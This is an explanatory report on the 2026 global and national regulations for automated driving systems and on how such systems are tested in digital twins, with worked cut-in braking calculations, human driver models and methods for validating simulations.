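# Requirements for AI driving systems: testing in digital twins and on test sites, transparency to operators, and handover of control to human drivers

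## What automated driving systems do and the rules they must meet

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all the driving while it is active, at least on the roads and in the conditions its maker built it for. Some systems drive taxis with nobody at the wheel, while others drive a car along a motorway and hand control back to the driver before the exit. The robotaxi fleets of China and the United States more than doubled in 2025, to 8,000 vehicles in over two dozen major cities, according to International Energy Agency figures in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

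On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body in Geneva where governments agree on vehicle standards, adopted two regulations for automated driving systems: UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) called them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. Six weeks later China published its own mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026. The easiest way to learn the terms these rules share is to follow a single trip.

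### One trip on the motorway

For example, a car's ADS may be designed for motorways in dry weather. Once the driver joins a motorway and switches the system on, it performs the dynamic driving task while she uses her phone. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) breaks this task into six parts: steering, accelerating and braking, monitoring the surroundings, responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others with lights, horn and indicators. Choosing the destination and route is not part of the task and is left to the driver.

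An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which an ADS is designed to work. "Motorways in dry weather" is a crude example, and a real ODD is much more detailed. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft of GTR No. 26 requires a manufacturer to describe geographic limits, road types, road conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting, and the other road users that the system will meet.

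Half an hour later, heavy rain appears ahead, which is outside this car's ODD. The ADS issues a takeover request, a signal for the driver to resume driving. UN Regulation No. 157, an earlier rule for motorway systems, calls this signal a "transition demand". The driver is the fallback user, who need not watch the road while the ADS drives but must take over when asked.

If the rain begins 300 metres ahead and the car travels at 30 metres per second, the ADS can drive reliably for ten more seconds. This is the time budget. If the driver puts the phone away, looks up and makes her first deliberate steering movement after six seconds, her takeover time is six seconds, though she may not yet understand the traffic around her.

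She may also not react at all, because she is asleep or ill. The ADS then has to bring the car to a mitigated risk condition (MRC), a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash. Older texts call this a "minimal" risk condition, but "mitigated" is more accurate because a car stopped in a motorway lane is still in a dangerous place. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), an online catalogue of vehicle-regulation documents, Canada proposed in September 2026 that the new UN rules include examples of resting positions, ranging from a parking spot to the shoulder to the traffic lane.

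### Who watches the road, and who acts when the system fails

Engineers and regulators classify driving systems by the levels of SAE J3016, which run from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automation without ODD limits). The levels that matter for the rules differ in who watches the road and who acts when the system can no longer handle the situation.

At Level 2 the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the person at the wheel remains the driver and must keep watching. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE, the World Forum's parent body), governs this kind of driver assistance. The regulation warns that the better the assistance works, the more drivers trust it and the less they supervise it, up to the point of mistaking it for full automation. It therefore requires the car to monitor the driver's hands or eyes, but acknowledges that such monitoring cannot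 directly detect a driver who is looking at the road while thinking about something else.

At Level 3 the system watches the road and the human takes over when asked, as on the motorway trip. At Level 4 the system watches the road within its ODD and, if it cannot continue, reaches an MRC without anyone's help, so a Level 4 taxi can travel empty. The boundary between the two levels is not sharp, because a Level 3 car also needs some way to stop when its fallback user does not respond. But of the two, only Level 3 relies on a person being ready to take over for its design to be safe.

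The legal boundary between driver assistance and automated driving falls between Level 2 and Level 3, but published summaries sometimes misplace it. Despite their name, automated lane keeping systems perform the whole driving task in their domain, and the European Commission's 2022 regulation refers to UN Regulation No. 157, which covers these systems, as the rule for cars that drive themselves part of the time. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), for instance, classes No. 157 as a rule for lower-level driver assistance.

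### Separate modules or one trained model

Two kinds of software can perform the driving task. In a modular design, a perception module turns camera, radar or lidar data into a list of objects, such as a cyclist 40 metres ahead. A prediction module estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds, and a planning module picks a path and a speed. Engineers can read each module's output, so after a collision they can check whether the perception module missed the cyclist or the prediction module estimated her position wrongly.

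An end-to-end system replaces this chain with one trained model that maps sensor data to a driving path or to control commands. In a paper for the UN working group in October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan said that end-to-end systems respond more flexibly to traffic, and that they cost less to deploy because they depend less on high-definition maps. Japan also warned that it is hard to see how the model reaches a decision, to reproduce a given behaviour, and to trace the root cause of an accident.

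These worries come from the way such software stores what it has learned. In a conventional program, an inspector can find and read the line containing a rule such as "brake if the gap falls below two seconds". A trained model instead multiplies and adds using a very large set of numbers, which the training process adjusted until the outputs matched the examples. No single number represents a rule about cyclists. An inspector with the complete file can run the model on any image and observe the result, but nobody can tell from reading the file what the model will do with untried images. Most modular systems also use trained models for perception, so they share part of the problem, but they leave a readable record between the stages.

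Regulators have two partial answers so far. The new UN framework assumes that an ADS does not go on learning in the vehicle in a way that changes how it drives, as the law firm Bennett Jones notes on Mondaq. The vehicle therefore runs the software that the manufacturer tested until the next update. The Netherlands has proposed a broader approach, an "AI management system", under which authorities would examine how a manufacturer handles training data, model development and changes instead of writing product-specific tests for the model. Requirements specific to end-to-end systems are further off. Japan's plan begins with identifying the issues, and the working group that would amend the two UN texts has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts.

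### The rules and their legal force

Regulation No. 185 and GTR No. 26 have the same technical content but different legal force, because they belong to different treaties. Regulation No. 185 falls under the 1958 Agreement, whose 62 parties include the EU states, Japan and South Korea. These countries use type approval, in which a public authority examines a vehicle type and approves it before the manufacturer may sell it. The other parties that apply the regulation accept that approval without a further check. GTR No. 26 falls under the 1998 Agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China and does not provide for mutual recognition of approvals. A GTR is a template that each government has to write into its own law. The United States and Canada use self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that a vehicle meets the standards and no authority approves it beforehand.

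| Rule | What it covers | Status in autumn 2026 | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 171 | Level 2 driver assistance | In force since 22 September 2024 | Binding on the 1958 parties that apply it |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Level 3 automated lane keeping | In force since 2021 | Binding on the 1958 parties that apply it |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | ADS of Levels 3 to 5 in cars, buses, lorries and light four-wheelers | Not yet in force | Binding on the 1958 parties that apply it, with mutual recognition |
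| GTR No. 26 | ADS of Levels 3 to 5 | Adopted 24 June 2026 | None until a country adopts it in domestic law |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, amended by 2026/481 | Driverless vehicles in set areas or on set routes; automated valet parking | In force since September 2022; amendment since 24 March 2026 | Directly applicable in all EU states |
| China's GB 44721-2026 | Level 3 and 4 passenger and goods vehicles, except parking systems | Applies from 1 July 2027 | Mandatory in China |
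| United States | No federal safety rule for ADS | Voluntary guidance under revision | Self-certification to general vehicle standards |

No. 185 will probably enter into force at the end of January 2027. UN News reported in June that the new rules would do so in roughly a month, and law firms repeated it. But under the formal notice that the United Nations (2026) sent to governments on 30 July, the regulation counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months, and it enters into force on the day of its adoption. Objections from that many parties look unlikely, because more than half of the parties to the 1958 Agreement took part in the June vote and they voted unanimously.

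Until then, a motorway system like the one in the example needs approval in Europe under No. 157. The EU's own regulation would not fit it, because that regulation covers fully automated vehicles and, where these have a driver's seat, allows the switch between manual and automated driving only at a standstill. Europe's rules have also kept driverless fleets small, since the exemptions these vehicles relied on capped each type at 1,500 registrations a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) makes it possible to lift that cap for valet parking, where the car drives itself to a space at no more than 30 km/h.

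China based its standard, GB 44721-2026, on the GTR and added more detailed provisions. Among other things, a Level 3 system must monitor whether the driver is able to take over, according to 蔺 (2026) in *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测*, a report for the newspaper Beijing Business Today. Independent laboratories will run confirmation tests on tracks, on roads and in simulation. TechNode reports in *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026) that the standard replaces a voluntary one from 2024. The change matters for cars already on their way to market, since China conditionally approved two Level 3 models in 2025.

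The United States voted for GTR No. 26 but will probably not turn it into law. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, says that each party voting in favour is expected to start a domestic process, and that a party that finds it cannot incorporate the text gives written notice of the reason. According to Sidley, the GTR is a poor fit for federal law, which requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, because it contains sentences such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision" with no measurable threshold. NHTSA has instead opened a docket on voluntary guidance, with comments due by 31 July 2027. In Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, which Representative Bob Latta introduced in February 2026, would replace state-by-state rules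 with a federal framework. For now, a manufacturer can sell an ADS in the United States without any federal authority having examined how it drives.

### The competent and careful driver

All these rules define "safe enough" by comparison with human driving, but the comparison differs. The UN texts require an ADS to be free from unreasonable risk and to drive at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver". China's comparator is a qualified and attentive driver who is performing the driving task. The EU regulation of 2022 defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations.

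Manually driven vehicles include those with drunk, tired or distracted people at the wheel, so an ADS could meet the EU definition and still fall short of a careful driver. The careful driver is therefore the stricter standard, but it is harder to measure. Crash statistics cover all drivers, and nobody keeps separate figures for those who were competent and careful throughout, so that driver has to be constructed from selected data or a model.

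The UN negotiators' draft guidance treats the careful driver as a general concept and lets manufacturers decide how to apply it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. A manufacturer may compare its system with a reference driver, check the system's behaviour against what such a driver would do, or combine the two, and has to explain its method. The guidance does not presume that any approach is better than another. This fits the design of the whole framework. In March 2026, Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the World Forum that the texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, on its safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe) and on monitoring after sale than on fixed tests with pass marks, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

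This is reasonable, because a fixed list of tests encourages manufacturers to design for those tests. The drawback is that two companies can measure their systems against different definitions of a careful driver and both win approval. Much will depend on how demanding the authorities are, and at first they will have no agreed guidance. The World Forum can adopt the guidance document in March 2027 at the earliest, about two months after No. 185 is due to take effect.

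### Tested, intelligible, able to hand back control

In practice, these rules set three requirements for an ADS. Its maker must test it before it drives in traffic, people must be able to find out what it is doing and why, and it must return control safely where a person remains the fallback. Engineers tend to treat these as separate problems for different specialists, but they are hard to solve in isolation.

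A car that brakes for a dummy pedestrian on a test track has passed in one situation. Whether it will also brake at dusk for a man pushing a bicycle depends on what it reacted to, which could be the dummy's shape, its movement, or perhaps the rail that carried it across the road. Without some insight into why the car braked, the result is little evidence of how it will behave on any other street. Explanations of the system's decisions also need testing, because they can sound right and be wrong. If the explanation is that the car braked for the pedestrian, testers can remove the pedestrian and see whether the car still brakes.

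Handing control back to the driver depends on both testing and transparency. The takeover request is useful only if the ADS detects its own limit early enough, and only tests can establish how early that is. The driver has a few seconds to learn that the problem is rain and not a lorry drifting into her lane, so what the car shows her affects how well she takes over. She also makes testing harder, because a simulation of the car alone can establish that the request appears ten seconds before the rain, but not how a driver who has been on her phone for half an hour will use that time.

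## How a driving system is tested in a digital twin

A digital twin is a virtual copy of a particular vehicle, road or test site, which engineers keep consistent with measurements of the original. A generic driving simulator can reveal many software faults, but it does not represent a specific real car or place. With a twin, engineers can compare the results with the original. For example, if the twin of a motorway junction shows the cameras losing the lane markings under a certain bridge at five in the afternoon, an engineer can drive there at that time and check.

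The US National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) defines a digital twin even more strictly. Data from the original must keep updating the twin, and the twin must make predictions that inform decisions, so that information flows in both directions.

Many projects use the term "digital twin" more loosely. *From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials* (Humnabadkar, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026) says that virtual replicas of driving environments are often called digital twins. According to LIMSWiki's *Digital twin*, the firm LNS Research applies the term to any executable model of a physical system, while researchers at the National Physical Laboratory object that this includes ordinary models that nobody updates with measurements.

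A typical case comes from AITHENA, an EU-funded project on testing AI for vehicles. *D4.2 Report on physical set-up, digital twin and hybrid testing approaches* (Gkentsidis, Munté and colleagues, 2025) describes how the automotive institute ika in Aachen rebuilt the Aldenhoven test track and its own research van in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The result is a twin because it copies a specific track and van, and it stays one only if someone measures the track again after the operator repaints a line or moves a barrier.

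### Building the road, the car and the traffic

Building the twin starts with a survey of the road. In *Autonomous Vehicle for Industry 5.0*, Sell, Malayjerdi and colleagues (2025), who build twins for a driverless shuttle bus in Estonia, describe two ways to create the scene. Software can turn aerial photographs with known coordinates into 3D terrain. This is quick for large areas, but the result may look too rough for high-fidelity simulation. Alternatively, a designer can assemble the scene from ready-made buildings, kerbs and trees, which takes more manual work but gives more control over the details. The scene also needs a map of where the lanes run and how they connect, because an image of a road doesn't contain this information.

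The car itself needs several models. Sell and colleagues give their shuttle three shapes: a plain box for calculating collisions, a finer shape for simulated sensors to detect, and a detailed exterior for visual realism. A vehicle-dynamics model turns commands into motion. It must include tyre grip and the time brake pressure takes to build up, or the virtual car will stop sooner than the real one.

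Each sensor needs a model too. A lidar measures distance with laser pulses, so the simulator traces a ray for each pulse and calculates where it hits. One lidar on a Siemens test car in the AITHENA project has 128 channels, takes 1,024 readings per channel on each turn and turns 20 times a second, so a full simulation has to trace about 2.6 million rays for each second of driving. Real sensors also return noise, miss dark surfaces and pick up spray from wet roads. The model has to imitate these faults, and whether the test results can be trusted depends largely on how closely it does so.

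The simplest way to move the other road users is to replay recorded paths. In AITHENA, the proving-ground company IDIADA drove a standard car-to-car test and logged the speed, position and heading of both cars. Siemens converted the logs into an OpenDRIVE file, which describes the road, and an OpenSCENARIO file, which describes how vehicles move on it. It then placed the manoeuvre on the bare track of the original test protocol and on Deurenseweg, a road in the Dutch town of Helmond. The Deurenseweg version widens the test, but it combines a real manoeuvre with a real road where that manoeuvre was never driven.

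A replayed car follows its recorded path whatever the automated car does. If the ADS brakes earlier than the original driver did, the car behind may drive into it, and the simulator will record a crash that a real driver would have avoided. Reactive traffic models solve this by letting each simulated driver adjust speed and lane to nearby vehicles, but the result then depends on how realistic those simulated drivers are. Results also vary by chance, so in one of their studies the AITHENA partners ran each traffic mix ten times with different random seeds.

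### Open loop and closed loop

Once the scene is ready, the driving software can run in it. In a closed-loop test, the simulator sends sensor data to the software, which returns steering and braking commands. The vehicle model then calculates the car's position a few hundredths of a second later, and the simulator produces new sensor data from that position. This cycle repeats until the run ends, so each decision the software makes changes the situation it faces next.

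In an open-loop test, the software receives a recorded drive frame by frame, and its output does not affect the frames that follow. Engineers compare that output with what the human driver did or with the objects that were really there. This takes few resources and suits perception, where engineers can check whether the detector found a cyclist, for example. For planning, it can be badly misleading. If a model always steers one degree too far to the left, the recording puts the car back in its lane at every frame, so the error stays at one degree. In closed loop at 30 m/s, the same car drifts sideways by about half a metre every second and is in the next lane within a few seconds. Gkentsidis and colleagues built a closed-loop environment for this reason, noting that AI-based planners in particular have difficulties in closed loop.

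Engineers also choose how much real hardware to use in a test. In a software-in-the-loop test, everything is virtual and the driving software runs on ordinary computers, so a company can run thousands of copies at once and stop any of them to look for a fault. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the software runs on the car's own computer, or the simulator is connected to real sensors, steering controllers or brake controllers. These tests must run in real time, so they are slower and more expensive.

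They are needed because tests run only in software can miss timing faults. Humnabadkar and colleagues report delays of 0.5 to 2 seconds for CarLLaVA, a camera-based driving model from 2024, even though it ran on a powerful graphics card. They say safe driving allows a delay of at most 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. A simulator that stops its clock while the software computes would hide the delay. On the road, a car closing on another at 10 m/s gets 10 metres closer for each second of delay.

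The loop can also include a person at a steering wheel, so that testers can study handovers. Alternatively, it can include a whole car that drives on a track while its sensors receive virtual traffic.

The simulator records the position of every road user throughout the run. From this record, a program can calculate whether there was a collision, how close the car came to other road users, how quickly it responded and how far it strayed from its path. Judging whether the car did well enough also requires someone to decide what it should have achieved, which is difficult.

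### The cut-in, worked through

A test begins with a situation described in words, such as "a slower car moves into the lane just ahead". Engineers call this a functional scenario. They turn it into a logical scenario by naming the quantities that can vary and giving each a range, such as a gap of 5 to 60 metres and a closing speed of 1 to 20 m/s. Fixing every value gives a concrete scenario, which a simulator can run and repeat.

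An automated car is travelling at 30 m/s when a car at 20 m/s moves in front of it and keeps its speed. The closing speed is 10 m/s. If the automated car needs 0.75 seconds before its brakes act, the gap shrinks by 10 × 0.75 = 7.5 metres. Braking at 6 m/s² then takes another 10² / (2 × 6) = 8.3 metres to remove the closing speed, so the car needs a gap of about 15.8 metres to avoid a collision. With a gap of 15 metres, it hits the other car at a closing speed of about 3 m/s, and with 10 metres, at more than 8 m/s.

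For any closing speed v, delay t and deceleration a, the gap needed is v·t + v²/(2a). Testers can sweep the ranges above in steps of 1 metre and 1 m/s, which takes 1,120 runs, and mark each run as a collision or an escape. The curve between the two groups is the boundary of avoidable collisions. The formula predicts where that curve should lie, so testers can learn from any departure from it. For example, if braking builds up at 12.65 m/s³ instead of instantly, the gap needed at 10 m/s rises from 15.8 to 18.1 metres.

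UN Regulation No. 157 requires the system to avoid a collision with a car that cuts in at a steady, lower speed if the time to collision is longer than v/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 seconds. Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, measured when the other car's front wheel is 0.3 metres past the lane marking. The rule applies only if the car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that point.

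At a closing speed of 10 m/s this comes to 11.8 metres, four metres less than the example car needs. A system that starts its 0.75-second delay only once the wheel has crossed the line will therefore fail. The delay has to start at least 0.4 seconds earlier, while the other car is still drifting towards the marking.

| Closing speed | Gap the example car needs, from the start of its delay | Gap at which No. 157 demands avoidance, with the wheel 0.3 m past the marking | Gap that No. 157's first driver model needs, from the first noticeable drift |
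|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 5.8 m | 3.8 m | 8.8 m |
| 10 m/s | 15.8 m | 11.8 m | 21.0 m |
| 15 m/s | 30.0 m | 24.0 m | 36.5 m |
| 20 m/s | 48.3 m | 40.3 m | 55.2 m |

The columns are measured from different moments, so they cannot be compared directly. For example, if the other car moves sideways at 1 m/s, it takes almost a second to go from the first noticeable drift to 0.3 metres past the marking. By then the 21.0 metres in the last column has fallen to about 12 or 13 metres, close to the regulation's 11.8. A slower drift would give the driver model more warning.

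### The careful driver as a pass mark

That driver model is one of two in an annex to No. 157, and both quantify the "competent and careful" human driver. The tester runs a model through the same concrete scenario as the ADS. If the model avoids a crash, the scenario counts as preventable and the ADS must avoid a crash too. Otherwise, the scenario counts as unpreventable. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, a paper in the repository of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes this use of the models on motorways.

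The first model uses fixed thresholds. It does not respond to the other car until that car's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane, since cars normally wander that much. It then allows 0.4 seconds for assessing the risk and 0.75 seconds for reaching the brake, and it brakes only if the time to collision is under 2 seconds. Its braking reaches 0.774 g, about 7.6 m/s², within 0.6 seconds.

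The second model brakes in proportion to the danger. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, it calculates two distances: 20 metres, where comfortable braking at 4 m/s² would be enough, and 15.8 metres, where it would need its maximum of 6 m/s². The second distance matches the boundary in the example above because both use the same delay and deceleration. At 18 metres, about halfway between the two distances, the model brakes at roughly 5 m/s².

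The second model also brakes as a precaution in case the other car suddenly brakes hard, and its formulas can make it do so when few people would. Suppose the slower car is 60 metres ahead in the next lane, 0.2 metres off the centre of that lane and drifting towards the automated car's lane at 0.25 m/s. At their present speeds, the cars are six seconds apart. The first model would not react. The second calculates that the two paths could meet and that 60 metres would be too little if the other car braked hard, so it brakes at 4 m/s².

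*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tested both models against real drivers in 38 near-crashes. These came from SHRP2, a study that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 American volunteers over two years. In each near-crash, another car had cut in and the driver had braked in time to avoid a collision. The researchers reconstructed the movements from video, removed the driver's braking so that the driver's car continued at constant speed, and let each model take over. The car that cut in kept to its original path.

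The first model generally braked later than the people, and it crashed in three of the 38 cases. The second generally braked much earlier, possibly because it was too sensitive to small sideways movements, which fits the example of the drifting car. Earlier work had compared the models only with ordinary traffic filmed from drones.

The sample does favour the human drivers, because it contains only near-crashes, which by definition they escaped, and leaves out drivers who steered away or whom annotators judged to be distracted. Even so, a model meant to represent a careful driver should not crash where 38 ordinary drivers did not. A model that brakes too late classifies some avoidable crashes as unpreventable, which excuses an ADS that has them. If the model brakes too early, holding the ADS to that standard would require more than a person could do, which burdens the manufacturer but does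 not directly endanger anyone.

According to the draft guidance that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, manufacturers who choose their own reference driver under the new UN rules should account for national differences and select and process their data on human drivers appropriately. An authority that receives a comparison with such a driver should ask for the check that Olleja and colleagues made.

### Finding the dangerous scenarios

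A grid works well for two quantities, but No. 157 also lists lane width, road grip, lighting and the other car's sideways speed among the things that can vary. With ten values for each of these four, the 1,120 runs become 11.2 million. Weather multiplies the number again. The AITHENA partners defined 50 conditions for every traffic situation by combining five sun positions in each of three seasons with two to four kinds of weather per season.

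Testers can reduce the number of runs by covering every pair of values instead of every full combination. Each run covers many pairs, so ten quantities with five values each need a few dozen runs instead of almost ten million. Gkentsidis and colleagues justify this with research from the US standards institute NIST, which found that one or two parameters cause most software failures. However, that research concerned software in general. A trained vision model may well fail only when low sun, a wet road and a white lorry occur together, and a test of pairs can miss this.

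Random sampling works better when many quantities vary. The tester draws each concrete scenario from the distribution seen in real traffic, so the share of runs that fail estimates the share on the road. But real traffic is mostly harmless. If a system fails in one cut-in out of 100,000, a thousand random runs will almost certainly include no failures.

To find failures, an adversarial search program runs a scenario, measures how close it came to a crash, changes the scenario's values and keeps the changes that brought it closer to one. Continental's French branch used one such method, SIMOOD, in AITHENA. A genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates the most successful candidates, first looked for image disturbances that made a vision model give more wrong answers on its own training data. The engineers then applied these disturbances in CARLA to see whether they led to a hazard, because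 many perception errors do not. Gkentsidis and colleagues say the method can turn safe scenarios into unsafe ones. Adversarial search is valuable for finding faults, but it does not show how often they would occur, and a search without limits will find crashes that would not happen on a real road.

Importance sampling combines the two aims. The tester deliberately runs dangerous scenarios too often and then corrects for it:

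p_fail = (1/N) Σ 1[failure at x_i] · p(x_i)/q(x_i)

Here p_fail is the estimated probability that the system fails in a cut-in on real roads, N is the number of runs, and x_i is the concrete scenario in run i. The symbol Σ adds up the terms for runs 1 to N. The term 1[failure at x_i] equals 1 if the system failed in run i and 0 if it did not. The term p(x_i) is the likelihood of that scenario in real traffic, and q(x_i) is its likelihood under the tester's sampling. Dividing p(x_i) by q(x_i) reduces the weight of scenarios that are more likely in the tester's sampling than in real traffic.

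Suppose one in 10,000 real cut-ins is both close and fast, and the tester draws half of all runs from this group, otherwise keeping the proportions of real traffic. Each run from this group gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If 50 of 1,000 runs end in failure, all of them in this group, the estimate is 50 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or one failure in 100,000 cut-ins. Plain random sampling would need more than five million runs to be equally precise.

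The method works only if the tester samples every kind of scenario in which the system could fail, since a failure that never comes up adds nothing to the sum. The tester must also know how common the dangerous scenarios are in real traffic, and data on them are scarce. If close, fast cut-ins are ten times as common as assumed, the true failure rate in the example is ten times the estimate, and the tester can't discover the error by running more simulations.

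### Scenes rebuilt from drive logs and generated traffic

Building a scene by hand is slow, which limits how many roads a company can copy. Neural reconstruction instead builds the scene from the logs of an ordinary drive. In a technique called Gaussian splatting, a program represents the street as a large set of coloured, partly transparent blobs in 3D space. It renders the blobs from the position of the car's camera, compares the result with the recorded image and adjusts them until the two match. DrivingGaussian, one of the systems that Humnabadkar and colleagues cover, uses a version of this technique for driving scenes.

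Once the program has fitted the scene, it can render the street from positions where the camera never was. A closed-loop test depends on this because as soon as the ADS brakes earlier or steers differently than the driver did in the log, it needs camera images that nobody recorded. Small departures from the recorded path are easier to render than large ones. If the ADS moves a whole lane to the left, its view may include the side of a parked van that no camera captured, and the program has to estimate what that side looks like. The resulting smears and holes can cause errors in the perception software, so a failure may come from the reconstruction rather than the ADS.

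Learned world models generate the scene itself. Such a model is trained on large amounts of driving video to predict the next images from the previous ones, and often also from the car's steering and braking. Engineers can then use it to generate situations that no test car has met, such as a mattress falling off a lorry in the rain. The survey by Humnabadkar and colleagues includes MagicDrive, which produces driving video, and Cosmos-Transfer1, a 2025 system that generates video controlled by several kinds of input. The researchers consider world models promising for predicting future states and producing synthetic video. They think more work is needed on using vision-language models, which combine images with text, to create rare cases on demand.

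A conventional simulator calculates every position before it draws the image, so it can determine exactly whether two cars touched. A world model that produces only images has no record of positions, and a car may change size or vanish between frames. One remedy is to have a conventional simulator move the road users and use the learned model only to generate the images, from inputs such as a depth map and the outlines of objects. The positions are then exact, but if the model leaves a pedestrian out of the image, the simulator can record a collision with someone the cameras could not have seen.

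## How far simulated results can be trusted

A pass in simulation is evidence about a real car only if the simulated car behaves like the real one in the respects that determined the result. No digital twin matches its original in every respect, and an error that does not affect the result of one test can reverse the result of another.

### Where the twin differs from the road

Simulated sensors often make fewer errors than real ones. A real lidar pulse can bounce off a shop window and return late, so the lidar reports an object that is not there. A simulator that follows each pulse only to the first surface never produces this false detection.

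In *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (2024), Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre sort lidar and radar models into three classes. A low-fidelity model takes the list of road users straight from the simulator and at most leaves out those hidden or outside the sensor's field of view, so it never misses a car in plain sight. A medium-fidelity model adds missed and false detections and the effects of weather and an object's material. A high-fidelity model calculates the physical signal itself. Ciuffo and colleagues want manufacturers to use the highest fidelity wherever perception is critical to the test.

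The car's movement is also hard to simulate, because tyre grip changes with wear, temperature and water on the road. A vehicle model fitted to data from new tyres on a dry track will stop in a shorter distance than a real car with worn tyres in the rain. The twin may also leave out software delays.

Simulated road users are often easier to deal with than real ones. If every simulated driver slows down to let the ADS merge, the system may look good at merging even though it has never been tested with a driver who closes the gap.

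Small errors of this kind can change a test result. In the cut-in from the previous section, the car needs a gap of v·t + v²/(2a), so an error in the delay t changes the required gap by that error times the closing speed v. At 10 m/s, a simulation that models the delay 0.2 seconds too short puts the required gap at 13.8 metres instead of 15.8. If the actual gap is 14 metres, the virtual car avoids a collision by less than 20 centimetres, while the real one hits the car ahead at a closing speed of 4.7 m/s.

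Two errors can also cancel each other out. If the virtual car's delay is 0.2 seconds too short and its brakes are too weak (4.84 m/s² instead of 6 m/s²), the twin still gives the right boundary at 10 m/s.

| Closing speed | Gap the real car needs | Twin with the short delay | Twin with the short delay and weak brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 5.8 m | 4.8 m | 5.3 m |
| 10 m/s | 15.8 m | 13.8 m | 15.8 m |
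| 20 m/s | 48.3 m | 44.3 m | 52.3 m |

An engineer who compared this digital twin with the real car only at 10 m/s would approve the twin. But it would miss some collisions that happen in real cut-ins at 5 m/s, and at 20 m/s it would predict some that the real car could avoid.

### Verification, validation and uncertainty

Verification checks whether a simulator solves its own equations correctly. In the cut-in, an engineer can compare the simulated braking distance with v²/(2a) calculated by hand. A simple simulator that moves the car forward in steps of 0.05 seconds, using the speed at the start of each step, makes the braking distance from 10 m/s about 25 centimetres too long. Halving the step should halve the error, and if it doesn't, the code probably contains a fault. But the simulator can pass this check whether its brake delay is set to 0.55 or 0.75 seconds, because the check doesn't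 compare it with a real car.

Validation compares a model's results with reality, and UNECE Regulation No. 171 ties it to the model's intended use. A digital twin accurate enough for parking may be too inaccurate for motorway driving. Engineers also have to keep validation separate from calibration, in which they adjust the model until it matches measurements. A model adjusted to fit ten track runs will match those runs, so Ciuffo and colleagues advise validating it on other scenarios.

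Uncertainty estimation gives the range in which the true result probably lies. It usually begins with a sensitivity analysis, in which engineers change the inputs slightly to see which ones affect the result most. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, an extra 0.1 seconds of delay adds 1 metre to the gap the car needs, and a 10% loss of deceleration adds 0.9 metres. At 20 m/s, the same delay adds 2 metres, but the same loss of deceleration adds 3.7 metres because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Measuring deceleration precisely is therefore more important in faster scenarios.

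The engineers then estimate the result's uncertainty, often with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the run many times with inputs drawn at random from their likely ranges. Suppose the delay has a standard deviation of 0.05 seconds and the deceleration one of 0.3 m/s², and the two vary independently. At 10 m/s, the gap needed then has a standard deviation of about 0.65 metres. A cautious tester might add twice that amount and count a gap as safe only if it is at least 17.1 metres. Regulation No. 171 calls for manufacturers to use safety margins of this kind, in proportion to the uncertainty.

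Some of the uncertainty is random, since a car never brakes exactly the same way twice. The rest comes from ignorance, for example about the grip of a particular road surface, and better measurements can reduce it. A Monte Carlo simulation covers only the uncertainty that engineers put into it. If they assume the delay is 0.55 seconds, give or take 0.05, but it is really 0.75, they will not discover the error even by running the simulation a million times.

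### Comparing a track run with its virtual copy

To validate a twin, engineers first drive a concrete scenario several times on a track and log positions, speeds, braking and sensor data. They then run the same scenario in the twin. They must use the measured values rather than the planned ones, because a target car meant to close at 10 m/s may have closed at 9.6 m/s.

Ciuffo and colleagues suggest comparing simulated and real tests in three steps. In the first two, the virtual car follows the path that the real car drove, and engineers compare the raw sensor data, then what the perception software detected. In the third, the ADS drives the virtual car, and they compare the whole test. This order helps them locate errors. If the detections match but the virtual car still stops sooner than the real one, the error is probably in the timing or the vehicle model. Ciuffo and colleagues also recommend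 testing the models separately, for instance by braking with the pedal at various positions. Such tests would expose the two errors that cancel out in the table above.

It is not enough to check that both cars avoided a collision, because one may have done so by 3 metres and the other by 10 centimetres. Engineers therefore compare whole curves, such as deceleration over time. A common measure is the root mean square error:

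RMSE = √[(1/N) Σ (y_sim,i − y_real,i)²]

Here N is the number of moments compared, and y_sim,i and y_real,i are the simulated and measured values at moment i. Squaring the differences gives large ones more weight. Correlation, which the guidance also lists, can mislead, because the simulated and measured curves would have a perfect correlation of 1 even if the virtual car always braked half as hard as the real one.

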